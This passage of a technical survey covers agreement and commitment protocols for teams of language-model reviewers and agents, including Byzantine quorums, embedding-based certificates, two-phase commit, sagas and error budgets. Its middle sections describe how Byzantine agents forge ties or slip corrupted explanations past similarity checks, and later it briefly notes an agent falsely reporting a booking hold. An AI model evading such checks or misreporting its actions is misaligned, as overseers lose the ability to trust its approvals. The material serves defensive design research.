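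Reviewers can also cast the same vote while disagreeing about the facts. One may approve the access request because it believes the account has no inherited roles, and another because it found an inherited role and thinks it harmless. A certificate records both approvals the same way, so if an engineer later confirms that the role exists, the certificate doesn't show which approvals depended on the false belief.

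### Ways to decide whether two plans match

He and Yu treat two plans as equivalent if they have the same outcome in the respects that matter to the application. They assume that a deterministic function can sort plans into classes with equivalent outcomes, and they leave each company to justify that assumption for its own system.

The simplest approach is to have only one plan. In He and Yu's cloud prototype, every reviewer signs the hash of the same fixed-field execution contract and adds its own rationale. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes how to ensure that the same contents always produce the same hash. A program writes the fields in a fixed order, labels each value with its type and uses one standard encoding.

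If several agents write their own answers, a program has to compare them. *The Equivalence Principle* describes several tests for doing this on GenLayer, a blockchain platform whose programs can call language models. One machine proposes a result, and the others usually repeat the task and compare answers. The strictest test requires an exact match after normalisation, such as sorting the fields. A looser one compares only the fields that contain the decision, such as the winner and score of a match, and ignores the written analysis. The platform still stores the first machine's analysis, although no other machine has agreed to it. For numbers, the test can allow a tolerance, such as 2% for a price. For complex text, a language model can judge whether two answers are equivalent. GenLayer suggests reducing the problem to fields or numbers where possible, and warns that checking only the format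 of an answer is not consensus.

Different steps can also lead to the same outcome. *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark for planning under constraints, therefore simulates a plan's actions and checks whether they reach the goal. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) compares each plan with several reference plans, because a single reference can be too strict. Both methods need a formal description of what every action does, and writing one raises the same question of meaning. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) compares the conditions in machine-written descriptions with those in reference versions. A language model proposes which conditions mean the same thing, but two of the researchers check every match by hand.

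An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts should have similar lists. A program can then measure how far apart any two plans are by comparing their embeddings, even if the plans have no fields or formal description.

### How H-CSC certifies an explanation

*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether embeddings can support a certificate. In its protocol, H-CSC (Hierarchical Certified Semantic Commitment), ten agents read evidence about a climate claim. Each submits a verdict (supported, refuted or insufficient evidence) and a written explanation. Up to two agents may be Byzantine. A broadcast protocol gives every honest agent the same set of submissions, and each runs the same program on them.

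The program takes the verdict with the most votes, which needs at least 2f + 1 of them, or five. It then looks for a core of at least five explanations for that verdict whose embeddings all lie within 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees) of a central one. The round can end in three ways:

- If there is such a core, the agents certify the verdict together with a combined embedding of the core's explanations.
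- If there is no core but the verdict leads by at least one vote, they certify only the verdict.
- Otherwise, the program aborts and records the reason.

Two groups of five agents out of ten may have no members in common, so the usual quorum argument doesn't rule out contradictory certificates. H-CSC prevents them because honest agents sign only the result of the shared program, and any five signatures include at least three honest ones.

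The agents must sign identical strings, but the same embedding can differ slightly from one computer to another. The program therefore takes the geometric median of the core's embeddings, as DecentLLMs does with scores, and rounds every number in the result before hashing it. If it rounds to three decimal places, 0.12341 and 0.12343 both become 0.123, so both computers get the same digest. But 0.12349 and 0.12351 become 0.123 and 0.124, which produce completely different digests.

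Xu and colleagues prove that no rounding step removes this problem. They rounded to the nearest millionth, but encoding the same texts in another computing environment changed some numbers by up to 0.36 millionths. They roughly estimate that two computers with these different environments would produce the same digest less than 1% of the time. Rounding to the nearest hundredth would make mismatches rare, but it could move the combined embedding by about a fifth of the permitted radius. A company using this method would need identical software and compatible hardware on every machine.

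### Why H-CSC cannot certify more decisions than a vote

Byzantine agents can add at most f votes to the winning verdict. If the verdict leads by more than f votes, it would still lead without those votes, so more honest agents chose it than any other verdict. H-CSC can guarantee this if its core of similar explanations includes more than (n + f)/2 of the n agents.

The containment lemma of Xu and colleagues shows that a core this large always comes with a lead of more than f votes. If the core has c members, they all chose the same verdict, and at most n − c agents chose another. So

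lead ≥ c − (n − c) = 2c − n > (n + f) − n = f

With ten agents and f = 2, the core needs seven members. At most three agents can then disagree, which leaves a lead of at least four.

A certified majority vote that requires a lead of more than f can therefore certify every decision for which H-CSC offers the same guarantee. Comparing explanations can add information to a certificate, but it cannot extend the guarantee to more decisions. On 50 claims, the two methods certified the same ones, 72% of the total when the Byzantine agents had not seen the honest submissions and 64% when they had. Large cores alone covered 34% and 28% of the 50 claims, and H-CSC certified the rest of those it certified by falling back on the verdict.

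### How two votes can certify the minority verdict

On one of the 50 claims, five honest agents chose "insufficient evidence" and three chose "supported". Both Byzantine agents also chose "supported", which tied the vote at five to five. H-CSC's published tie-break rule puts "supported" first, so the program selected that group. The group's five members met the quorum, and their explanations were similar enough to form a core. H-CSC then certified both the verdict and its meaning, although most honest agents had chosen "insufficient evidence".

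The program had checked the size of the lead only when it certified a verdict alone. In this round, the Byzantine agents had not seen the honest votes, so the tie was a coincidence. An attacker that reads the votes first could create a tie deliberately, with one vote fewer than it would need to win outright.

Xu and colleagues fixed the flaw with four lines of code that require a lead of at least one vote in both cases. The share of claims certified fell from 90% to 88% when the Byzantine agents had not seen the honest submissions and stayed at 92% when they had.

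The fix stops ties but not narrow wins. Suppose four honest reviewers reject the access request, three honest reviewers approve it, and two Byzantine reviewers also approve it. The approvals win by five to four, which meets both H-CSC's quorum of five and the new rule. Requiring a lead of three would prevent this, but in the experiment it reduced the share of certified claims to 72% and 64%. With nine reviewers, the classical quorum of six or seven gives the same protection, because six approvals leave at most three votes on the other side.

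### Honest explanations vary more than attacks do

An attacker can also vote with the honest majority and corrupt only the explanation. Xu and colleagues' first attacks could not test this, because they targeted a different verdict and the program usually put them in another group before comparing embeddings. The researchers then wrote attacks that kept the honest verdict and cited real evidence. Some changed the scope of the conclusion, for example by lengthening the period it covered. Others replaced the reasoning with an argument that the evidence did not support.

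H-CSC issued a certificate in all ten rounds with these attacks, and the certified core always included a corrupted explanation. Honest explanations were a median of 0.528 radians from their centre, but a tenth were more than 0.992 radians away. The median distance for attacks was between 0.58 and 0.85 radians, depending on the type. A radius wide enough to keep 90% of honest explanations would therefore admit at least half the attacks of every type. A smaller radius doesn't help, because H-CSC then finds fewer cores and falls back on certifying everyone who chose the verdict. Reducing the radius from 0.85 to 0.45 raised the share of attacks admitted from 85% to 100%.

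They also tried other tests. The table shows how many attacks each one caught when set to wrongly flag 5% of honest explanations. The ranges cover attacks with and without an instruction to imitate honest wording.

| Test | Shifted scope | Replaced reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0–2% | 6–8% |
| Shared vocabulary | 38–40% | 68–80% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 10–30% | 40–50% |
| Same evidence cited | 0% | 0% |

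The vocabulary test lists the words that appear in more than half of the other explanations and measures how closely an explanation's own words match that list. It needs no trained model, and because it only counts words, every computer gets the same score. Xu and colleagues say at one point that no filter can work on free text, but the vocabulary test's result contradicts this claim. They attribute the encoder's poor performance to its training, which teaches it to ignore wording and preserve topic and stance, neither of which the attacks changed.

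The vocabulary test may have worked partly by detecting unusual wording rather than bad reasoning. A separate experiment included honest statements that a model had deliberately reworded. An auditor had only a compact record of the group's explanations and had to tell faithful accounts of them from corrupted ones. With the same 5% allowance for mistakes, the auditor caught 19% of the corrupted accounts using a record based on words and 21% using one based on embeddings. An ordinary hash caught none, because any rewording changes it. Such a record could help a company that has deleted the explanations for privacy reasons. Anyone who still has them can recalculate the embedding, so certifying it adds nothing.

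A more basic weakness of the vocabulary test is that it cannot distinguish plans that arrange the same words differently, such as "delete the log after copying the table" and "delete the table after copying the log". Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could copy the honest vocabulary and change how the words relate, but they did not test this attack.

### Restricting what agents can write

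The researchers then changed the format of the explanations on eight claims and measured distances from the honest centre, in radians.

| Format | Median honest explanation | 90% of honest explanations within | Median attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, up to 120 words | 0.430 | 0.679 | 0.671 |
| Fixed fields | 0.329 | 0.626 | 0.674 |
| Answer of up to six words | 0.020 | 0.435 | 0.689 |

With short answers instead of prose, the median distance for honest answers fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, while the attacks stayed about as far away as before. The median attack was then well outside the range of most honest answers, which reversed the earlier problem. But the honest answers were nearly identical strings, so a program could compare them without embeddings.

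Fixed fields, the format closest to an execution contract, helped much less, moving the median attack only 0.049 radians beyond the range that contained 90% of honest explanations. The vocabulary test caught 75% of attacks written in fixed fields and 81% of those written in prose, but with only 16 attacks per format, that difference could be due to chance. The attacks were cruder than the earlier ones, so all of these detection rates are probably too high.

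### Nine reviewers and a plan in fixed fields

For the write-access request, one agent can fill in a form with the account, the tables, the permitted operations, and the start and end times, so the company doesn't have to compare plans. All nine reviewers then sign the same hash of the completed form. They may still interpret a field differently, so the fields should contain values that a program can look up. A list of exact permissions is safer than "write access to production", which leaves unclear whether inherited roles are included.

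The form could also ask each reviewer a few short questions about its reasons, such as whether the account inherits any roles and whether the change crosses the isolation boundary. He and Yu include a similar check in their certificates, which combine approvals only if the reviewers report the same class of outcome.

Suppose seven reviewers approve a request, but four of them answer that the account inherits no roles and three that it inherits a harmless one. A plain count with a quorum of seven would approve the request, but a rule that also requires seven matching answers would not. A program could settle the disagreement by looking up the account's live permissions. As with H-CSC, the extra condition can only reduce the number of approvals. Each added question is another way for a good request to fail, so the company should ask only about facts that would change the decision.

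### What remains untested for long plans

H-CSC's tests used single claims with three possible verdicts and explanations of a paragraph or less. A deployment plan may have dozens of steps. Changing one step could make the plan dangerous, but an embedding or vocabulary test might miss the change because it alters only a small share of the words. Honest agents could also order and describe the steps in more ways, so their plans might differ from one another even more than the short explanations did. The experiments did not measure either effect.

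Splitting a long plan into short forms would make each step easier to compare, but the group would still have to certify how the steps fit together. Two plans can contain the same steps and differ only in whether a backup comes before a deletion. A program can compare the order if the form records it, but it can't determine whether the form omits an important dependency.

In *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems*, He and Yu propose certifying an operation when independent verifiers confirm that separately written proposals lead to an equivalent outcome. Their later work on honest quorums doesn't yet provide a guarantee for this case, since its main results cover reviewers who judge a single submitted plan. He and Yu note that extending these results to plans the reviewers write themselves would first require explicit rules for grouping the plans and deciding which are equivalent.

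## How a chosen plan becomes a binding commitment

Even if every agent understands a plan the same way, some may be unable to carry it out. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses the example of a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne that needs five bookings. Suppose five agents handle one booking each: the flight out, the Berlin hotel, the train to Cologne, the Cologne hotel and the flight home. Four vote for a particular week in June, but the Cologne hotel agent votes against it because no hotel there has a room that week. The plan wins by four votes to one. If the other four agents then make their bookings, the traveller pays for most of a trip and has nowhere to stay for the two nights in Cologne.

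### Choosing a plan and promising to carry it out

The vote is a form of consensus, which selects one plan for the whole group. The trip also needs atomic commitment, a procedure that ensures either every party carries out its part of the plan or none does. A majority can overrule an agent that prefers another week, but if no hotel room is available, the group can't carry out the plan however its members vote.

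A consensus protocol is supposed to reach a decision even if a few participants disagree or stop responding, whereas in atomic commitment one refusal cancels the plan. Adding parties to a plan therefore makes it more likely to fail, even though adding competent, independent voters makes a majority more reliable. Suppose each of five agents can deliver its part 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least three can deliver is 99.9%, but the chance that all five can is only 77%. With ten agents, the chance that all can deliver falls to 60%.

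A company can separate the agents that judge a plan from the parties that carry it out. The nine reviewers can vote on the write-access request because none of them makes the change, but the access-control service and the deployment tool must both accept it. For the trip, the agents could first find the weeks when all five bookings are available, then vote among those weeks.

### Two-phase commit

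*Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes two-phase commit, the standard procedure for atomic commitment. A coordinator first asks every participant to prepare. The Cologne hotel agent puts a room on hold, saves a record of the hold and replies "prepared", after which it can't withdraw on its own.

In the second phase, the coordinator commits the trip if all five agents have prepared. It saves this decision and tells them to confirm their bookings. If any agent refuses or takes too long to answer, the coordinator tells them all to abort, and they release their holds. The whole exchange takes 14 messages for five agents, or 12 if the coordinator shares a machine with the agent that starts the exchange.

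The procedure can get stuck if the coordinator crashes after every agent has prepared. The hotel agent can't tell whether the coordinator told the others to commit or decided to abort, so it can't safely confirm or release its room and has to keep the hold until someone repairs the coordinator. Appointing a replacement doesn't fully solve the problem, because two agents might then act as coordinator at the same time and send opposite instructions.

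Gray and Lamport's protocol, Paxos Commit, removes this block with consensus. It stores each agent's answer with a group of 2F + 1 record keepers and can continue if up to F of them crash. It runs a separate instance of Paxos, a consensus algorithm, for each of the five answers, and the trip goes ahead only if all five instances choose "prepared". If an agent doesn't answer, the protocol can record "aborted" for it so that the others can move on. With three record keepers, the five agents need 17 messages instead of 12.

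The record keepers decide by majority, but they can't overrule the hotel agent, because they can record "prepared" for it only if it sent that answer. *Consus* (2016) describes how Google's Spanner database combines the two methods differently, running ordinary two-phase commit and using Paxos to make each participant fault tolerant.

These protocols handle only crash faults and rely on participants to keep what they have saved. A language model might report "prepared" without having placed a hold, so a program should check for the hold in the hotel's booking system and report the result.

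Real holds also expire. If the hotel holds the room only until 6 p.m., a crashed coordinator can't block it forever, but the group may end up with only part of the trip booked. For example, the coordinator could commit at 5:59 and its message could reach the hotel at 6:01, after the hotel has released the room and the other four agents have confirmed. Deciding well before the earliest expiry makes this less likely, but no safety margin can rule it out if message delays have no upper limit.

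### Sagas and compensating actions

Two-phase commit makes every participant keep its resources on hold until the slowest one is ready. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed another method for database transactions that last hours or days. A saga divides the work into smaller transactions that take effect immediately, and pairs them with compensating transactions that reverse their effects. If T₁ to Tₙ are the steps and C₁ to Cₙ₋₁ are the compensations, the system guarantees one of two sequences:

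T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

If the Cologne hotel booking fails, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight out. Until it has finished, other customers can see the temporary bookings.

A compensating action reverses a step's effect but may not restore the earlier state. Suppose a flight has 100 reservations, the saga adds one, and another traveller then adds another, making 102. Resetting the count to 100 would erase the other traveller's reservation, so the compensation has to subtract one and leave 101. According to *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990), compensation guarantees only a consistent result, which may differ from what would have happened without the original transaction. For example, someone may have seen that the flight was full and booked with another airline.

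The cancellations also have to run after a crash. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe that many developers can write and test a saga, but few can make it handle a server crash correctly. They recommend durable execution, which runs each step exactly once and ensures that compensations run even after a failure.

### Actions with no true reversal

An agent can cancel a hotel booking, perhaps for a fee, but once it has sent an email, it can only send a correction. Deleting a file is also irreversible unless a copy exists. The system in *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore holds emails and other irreversible actions until the rest of the plan is ready and the plan commits. It runs reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the plan fails.

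The researchers tested their system on a workflow that mixed reversible steps with an irreversible one, sending an email. In 500 trials, something went wrong that should have stopped the email, such as a failed tool or a change in the data. Ordinary sagas sent it in 400 of these trials, and restarting from a saved checkpoint sent it in 200. The researchers' system sent it in none of them, and delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid trials. But when the researchers mislabeled the email, the system sent 300 of the 500 invalid ones. Someone therefore has to classify every tool correctly before agents use it.

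Delaying irreversible actions works best when a plan has only one, because it can come last. If there are two, the first may succeed and the second may fail permanently. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that their software can't prevent this, because the outside services would have to support a prepare step. An engineer can sometimes make an action reversible instead, for example by moving a file to a holding folder and deleting it a week later.

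### SagaLLM

Chang and Geng adapted sagas to language-model agents in March 2025 with a system called SagaLLM. Before executing a travel plan, SagaLLM pairs each booking with a cancellation and records which bookings depend on which. It also saves each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning outside the models' context, so that a later cancellation doesn't rely on a model's memory. Separate agents with short contexts check the work. If a check fails, the system runs the cancellations and replans the affected part of the trip.

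The experiments used four scheduling problems instead of real bookings. Two involved a family's Thanksgiving dinner and two involved travel to a wedding, and one of each pair added a disruption. In the disrupted dinner problem, the father's flight was due to land three hours late. Claude 3.7's revised schedule left a turkey unattended in the oven, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive and served dinner half an hour late.

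In the wedding problem, an accident at 1:00 p.m. tripled travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1 sent a driver named Pat to the airport at 1:05, although Pat had already been there under the original plan. SagaLLM's log is meant to prevent this kind of mistake. It applies the delay only to the part of the journey still ahead:

new travel time = time elapsed + delay factor × time remaining

If Pat left the airport at 12:50 on a 40-minute drive to the wedding, the drive now takes 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes. Pat arrives at 2:30, in time for the photographs at 3:00. Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled this alert correctly, but in their results GPT-o1 also produced a workable schedule, with Pat arriving at 2:30.

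The examples show why a planner needs a reliable record of what has happened. But they are weak evidence for SagaLLM itself, because Chang and Geng report individual schedules and no success rates. The tests also had no outside bookings to cancel, so they don't show whether the compensations work.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the compensation for each action, which the model may get wrong. *POLAR* (2026) adds that people can audit the rollback only after execution. Reviewers could avoid both problems by approving the compensations along with the plan. For the write-access request, they would check that someone can revoke the access and restore the edited table from a saved copy.

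### "Agentic Transaction"

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies similar ideas to a data-analysis agent. In each cycle, the agent explores the files, runs code, and then validates the result. A result enters the shared workspace and the agent's memory only if it passes validation. Otherwise, the system discards the attempt and retries up to twice.

One validation test uses a small language model to estimate how probable the agent's code is with and without the evidence from the exploration. If the evidence barely changes the probability, the code may not be based on it, so the system retries. The system also checks for execution errors and has a language model review the work.

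On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-science tasks, the system scored 74.6% with Qwen3.5, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code running the same model. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the scores were closer, at 77.4% and 74.2%, and the cost per task rose from $0.12 to $0.61. Sun and colleagues then used Qwen3.5 to compare several versions of the system on the benchmark's environmental tasks.

| Method | Score | Tokens per task |
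|---|---|---|
| Basic agent without the transaction design | 65.2% | 62,000 |
| Majority vote of three Claude Code runs | 75.2% | 1,121,000 |
| Transaction design, but failed attempts stay in memory | 78.3% | 333,000 |
| Full transaction design | 90.0% | 444,000 |

The full design beat the majority vote while using about 40% as many tokens. It was also more accurate than the version that kept failed attempts, which suggests that earlier mistakes mislead the agent if they stay in its memory. Among the six subject areas, its advantage over Claude Code was largest on the environmental tasks, and it had no advantage on archaeology.

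These results support checking work before building on it, but they don't cover atomic commitment between several parties. The agent could discard files in its own workspace, which is much easier than recalling an email or cancelling someone else's booking. No other party could refuse its part of the task. The validation depends partly on language models, so the system can still commit work containing mistakes that the models don't detect.

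### Who owes what to whom

A tally of four votes to one doesn't show who has to provide the hotel room. Researchers on multi-agent systems developed a more precise way to record such obligations long before language models. Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, traces its history. Early standards for agent communication defined messages by the sender's private beliefs, which outsiders couldn't check. Munindar Singh proposed defining them by public commitments instead. Researchers often write a commitment as

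C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

For example, the Cologne hotel agent might owe the traveller a room for two nights if the traveller pays a deposit by 6 p.m. If the traveller pays on time, the agent owes the room unconditionally; otherwise, the commitment lapses. An auditor can tell from the payment and booking records whether either side failed to do its part.

In the five-part trip, each agent is willing to book only if the other four do. If they all waited for someone else to book first, none would book. The prepare phase solves this by collecting all five conditional promises before any agent books. Liu also describes promise theory, which holds that an agent can promise only its own behaviour. Under this theory, the other four agents can't commit the hotel agent to anything by voting.

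Circumstances may change after everyone has committed. Jennings argues in *Commitments and conventions* (1993) that coordination needs both commitments and conventions, which are rules for when to reconsider commitments. In one of his sample conventions, an agent drops a commitment when it has met the commitment, can no longer meet it, or no longer has the reason for making it. In the last two cases, the agent must tell every agent whose work strongly depends on the commitment. It tells agents with weaker dependencies only if there is enough communication capacity.

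Suppose the traveller's meeting in Cologne is cancelled. The hotel agent no longer has a reason to keep the room, but before cancelling it should tell the agents handling the train and the flight home, because both bookings assume a stay in Cologne. In a joint commitment, the remaining members then have to decide whether the plan still makes sense.

Jennings also reports experiments by Kinny and Georgeff in which agents that never reconsidered their plans did better than agents that often reconsidered. Careful rules for when to reconsider became more valuable when conditions changed quickly. Language-model agents need such rules too, because a majority can disappear as agents revise their answers. Aegean's waiting period guards against this until the group decides, but not after agents have started to carry out the plan.

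### Approvals that go stale

Jennings notes that the longer an agent waits between making a commitment and acting on it, the more likely circumstances are to change. Suppose the deployment tool grants the write access 20 minutes after the reviewers approve it. If the production system changes at random six times an hour on average, the chance that nothing has changed is e^(−2), or about 14%. Cancelling the approval after any change would send most requests back for review. If the tool cancels approvals only when relevant permissions change, and this happens once every two hours on average, about 85% of approvals remain valid.

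An approval should therefore list the records it depends on and their versions, so that a program such as He and Yu's execution gate can check whether those versions are still current. Mohammadi and colleagues built a similar check into each transaction. Their system records what an agent has read and aborts the agent's transaction if an earlier one changes that information before the agent commits.

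The researchers tested it on four agents that handled the same orders, with some trying to cancel an order while others changed its delivery address. Locking an order during each tool call hardly helped, because another agent could change it while the first was still planning. In a test that also injected faults, a run counted as clean if it had no contradictory or outdated changes and no wrong or duplicate confirmations. Removing the check for outdated information reduced the share of clean runs from 84% to 65%. With three times as many faults, the share fell from 65% to 25%. The list of dependencies also has to be complete. When the researchers made it too narrow, 200 trials produced 66 violations.

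An approval can become outdated even when the system's data stays the same. For example, the operator who requested write access may have finished the job another way or moved to a different team. *Cordon* (2026) allows a transaction to commit only if it is valid under the user's current intent, the agent's current authority and the current policy. An expiry date gives some protection when nobody has recorded such changes.

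Permission to undo the work can expire too. If the account loses write access after an hour, it may not be able to reverse a bad edit found later. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on long-running agents, found only 27 with any rollback mechanism. None measured rollback of outside actions after the agent's authority had lapsed. The company should assign recovery to a separate account whose permission lasts longer.

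When an important condition changes, the affected parties have to consent again. A small price rise within the traveller's agreed budget may affect nobody else, but a new date for the Cologne hotel also affects the train and the flight home. Under Liu's proposal, a change to a commitment takes effect only after the other side signs it. If the other side neither signs nor objects within an agreed period, the change is escalated instead of counting as approved. Liu's experiment tested how the order of information affects a model's answers, not whether this rule prevents mistakes.

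### An experiment with real agent teams

None of these studies tested whether atomic commitment improves on a majority vote when each agent controls a different part of a plan. The closest evidence comes from customer-service tasks in which Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail. Their system finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, and most alternatives finished two or fewer. But restarting from a checkpoint finished 16, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two methods is better.

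A better test would give five agents control of five simulated booking services that keep every booking, cancellation and message. A benchmark that only reads data would not work, as *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* notes, because it has no side effects to reverse. The same agents would plan the same trips under three procedures:

- They take a majority vote and then make their bookings.
- They take a majority vote and use a saga to cancel bookings if a later step fails.
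- They take a majority vote, prepare all five bookings and commit only if every service has confirmed a hold and nothing relevant has changed.

The researchers would make some bookings impossible, crash the coordinator after every participant had prepared, change prices after approval and block some cancellations. They would also include trips without faults, to detect systems that avoid half-finished plans by aborting every plan. They would compare the team with a single agent in charge of all five services to see whether the team was necessary.

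The main results would be the shares of trips completed and left half finished, along with the number of wrong messages, unnecessary cancellations, delays and model calls. The researchers would need about 400 trips per procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60%. They should also compare holds reported by the agents with holds confirmed by the booking services. If half-finished trips disappeared only with confirmed holds, the main problem would be agents reporting holds they did not have, which a better voting rule would not fix.

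## Whether a safe approval threshold can be set when errors are probabilistic

A commit procedure carries out whatever the reviewers approved, including a harmful plan. The quorum therefore has to be large enough to stop bad plans and small enough to let good ones through. Classical protocols calculate it from the size of the group and the number of Byzantine members. Language-model reviewers also make honest mistakes, and the number varies from one request to the next.

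### Chance in the protocol and chance in the judgments

Engineers have long used chance to help machines reach consensus. Fischer and colleagues proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in an asynchronous system, but participants can escape a deadlock by tossing coins. According to the survey *Randomized protocols for asynchronous consensus*, runs that never end remain possible but have probability zero. For example, if eight participants each toss a coin every round, all eight coins match with probability 1/128 per round. The chance of no match in 1,000 rounds is about 0.04%, and it keeps falling with more rounds.

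Chance can also reduce the number of messages. The protocol in *Probabilistic Byzantine Fault Tolerance (Extended Version)* (2024) uses quorums of l√n out of n machines, where l is a small constant. With 100 machines and l = 2, a quorum is 20 instead of the usual 67. A verifiable random function picks each message's recipients, so a Byzantine machine can't choose which peers to flood. Two quorums this small may not overlap, but the chance of contradictory decisions falls exponentially with √n. In calculations for 1,000 machines, *QScale* (2025) shows that larger quorums and longer waits for confirmation make such failures rarer. The protocol in *Byzantine Consensus in the Random Asynchronous Model* (2025) needs only 2f + 1 participants. It assumes random message delays and repeats each phase until the correct participants have almost certainly heard from one another.

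Designers of these protocols can make failure less likely by adding rounds, machines or messages, because each addition brings fresh randomness. But if nine reviewers misjudge a request because a snapshot misled them, they will mostly make the same mistakes when asked again.

The number of Byzantine members is also uncertain. In *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) calculated how often Castro and Liskov's protocol would stay safe if each machine failed 1% of the time. Four machines were safe 99.94% of the time, and in the remaining cases two or more failed at once. Five machines with a quorum of four were safe 99.999% of the time but got stuck slightly more often. These figures assume that machines fail independently, although Frank and colleagues note that real failures cluster around events such as software updates. By the same calculation,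 if each of nine reviewers independently became Byzantine on 1% of requests, two or more would do so on 0.34% of them. A quorum designed to tolerate one Byzantine reviewer would guarantee nothing on those requests, even if the other reviewers judged well.

### Two budgets for honest mistakes

In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu keep the usual limit of f Byzantine reviewers and add two limits for the honest ones. Let F be the number of honest reviewers that approve a particular bad plan. The safety budget, e, is the smallest number for which

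P(F > e) ≤ δ

where δ is the risk that the company accepts. Let U be the number of honest approvals that a good plan loses because reviewers reject it, abstain, time out or return an answer that the program can't match with the others. The progress budget, u, is the smallest number for which

P(U > u) ≤ ε

where ε is the accepted risk of blocking a good plan.

Suppose one of the nine reviewers is Byzantine, and each of the other eight independently approves 20% of bad requests and fails to approve 10% of good ones. More than three of the eight approve a bad request 5.6% of the time, and more than four do so 1.04% of the time, so e is four if the company accepts a 5% risk. More than one of the eight fails to approve a good request 18.7% of the time, and more than two do so 3.8% of the time, so u is two at the same level of risk.

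The budgets depend on how much risk the company accepts as well as on the reviewers. If the company accepts only a 1% risk of exceeding the safety budget, e rises to five, and at 0.1% it rises to six.

### Three conditions on the quorum

A bad plan can collect f approvals from Byzantine reviewers and, unless the safety budget fails, at most e from honest ones. To keep it from passing, the quorum must satisfy

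q > f + e

The classical condition that rules out contradictory certificates, 2q − N > f, still applies. It can be written as

q > (N + f)/2

Neither budget appears in this condition. An honest reviewer may misjudge a request, but it signs only one verdict.

Finally, a good plan must be able to pass when the Byzantine reviewers stay silent and u honest approvals are missing:

q ≤ N − f − u

For nine reviewers with f = 1 and u = 2, the conditions give the following results.

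| Safety budget | Minimum to stop bad plans | Minimum for agreement | Maximum for progress | Quorum that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| e = 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | none |

The company can therefore use a quorum of six if it accepts a 5% risk of approving a bad request. If it insists on 1%, no quorum works with the same reviewers, because six would approve too many bad requests and seven would block too many good ones.

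Together, the conditions require N > 2f + e + u and N > 3f + 2u. With e = 5, the company could add a tenth reviewer and use a quorum of seven, as long as neither budget grew. If the new reviewer shared the others' blind spot, e would rise to six, and again no quorum would work.

If both budgets are zero, only the classical requirement N > 3f remains, so the smallest group has 3f + 1 members and a quorum of 2f + 1. A company could keep the classical rule by treating every mistaken reviewer as Byzantine, but it would need 3(f + e) + 1 reviewers. For f = 1 and e = 4, that is 16 instead of nine.

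He and Yu illustrate their conditions with invented figures for seven reviewers, one of them Byzantine. For a mixed panel with e = 2 and u = 1, only a quorum of five works. For a panel of seven copies of one model, with e = 5 and u = 2, no quorum works. He and Yu point out that stopping bad plans requires seven approvals, while making progress allows at most four. But agreement alone requires five, which is also more than four, so this panel would fail even if its honest reviewers never approved a bad plan.

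If recovering lost approvals cut u from two to one, the nine reviewers could use a quorum of seven, which would work with e = 5. However, accepting more approvals can also let more bad work through. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 answers whose payment depended on verdicts from language models. A more lenient program recovered 91 verdicts that a strict one could not use, and 67 of them released a payment. Human raters had judged 40 of those 67 answers to be below the required standard. A company that changes how it reads verdicts therefore has to measure both budgets again.

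### Equal correlations, different risks

We can't calculate e from each reviewer's error rate and the correlations between pairs, because these figures don't determine how often many reviewers err together. Chen showed this for cases where every model is wrong. The table shows how many wrong approvals each of two possible three-reviewer panels gives on 100 bad requests.

| Reviewers that wrongly approve | Panel A | Panel B |
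|---|---|---|
| None | 64 requests | 56 requests |
| One | 12 requests | 36 requests |
| Two | 24 requests | 0 requests |
| All three | 0 requests | 8 requests |

In both panels, each reviewer wrongly approves 20 requests and each pair errs together on eight, which gives a correlation of 0.25. If approval requires all three votes, panel A never approves a bad request and panel B approves 8% of them. If it requires only two, panel A approves 24% and panel B still approves 8%. Which panel is safer depends on the quorum and can't be determined from the correlations, which are the same in both panels.

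Larger panels have the same problem, even when no two reviewers' errors are correlated. If the eight honest reviewers err independently, five or more of them wrongly approve 1.04% of bad requests. But their errors could instead follow a pattern in which exactly five reviewers wrongly approve 8.7% of bad requests, exactly two approve 25.3%, and exactly one approves the other 66%, with the reviewers chosen at random for each request. Each reviewer would still err 20% of the time, and every pairwise correlation would still be zero. With a quorum of six and one Byzantine reviewer adding the sixth vote, the group could then approve 8.7% of bad requests, which is the worst case for uncorrelated pairs. If the pairwise correlation were 0.39, the average in Kohli's main test, the worst case would be about 29%.

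Error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how accurate a majority vote is. This has been known since at least 2008, when Kaniovski's *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* showed how to calculate the best and worst results compatible with given error rates and correlations. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, notes that the problem arises even with three voters. Limits based on pairs can also be far too pessimistic. *More, better or different?* (2024) gives the example of a jury in which a bare majority of members is right every time. The majority verdict is always correct, but the accuracy that the pairwise limit guarantees falls to zero as the jury grows.

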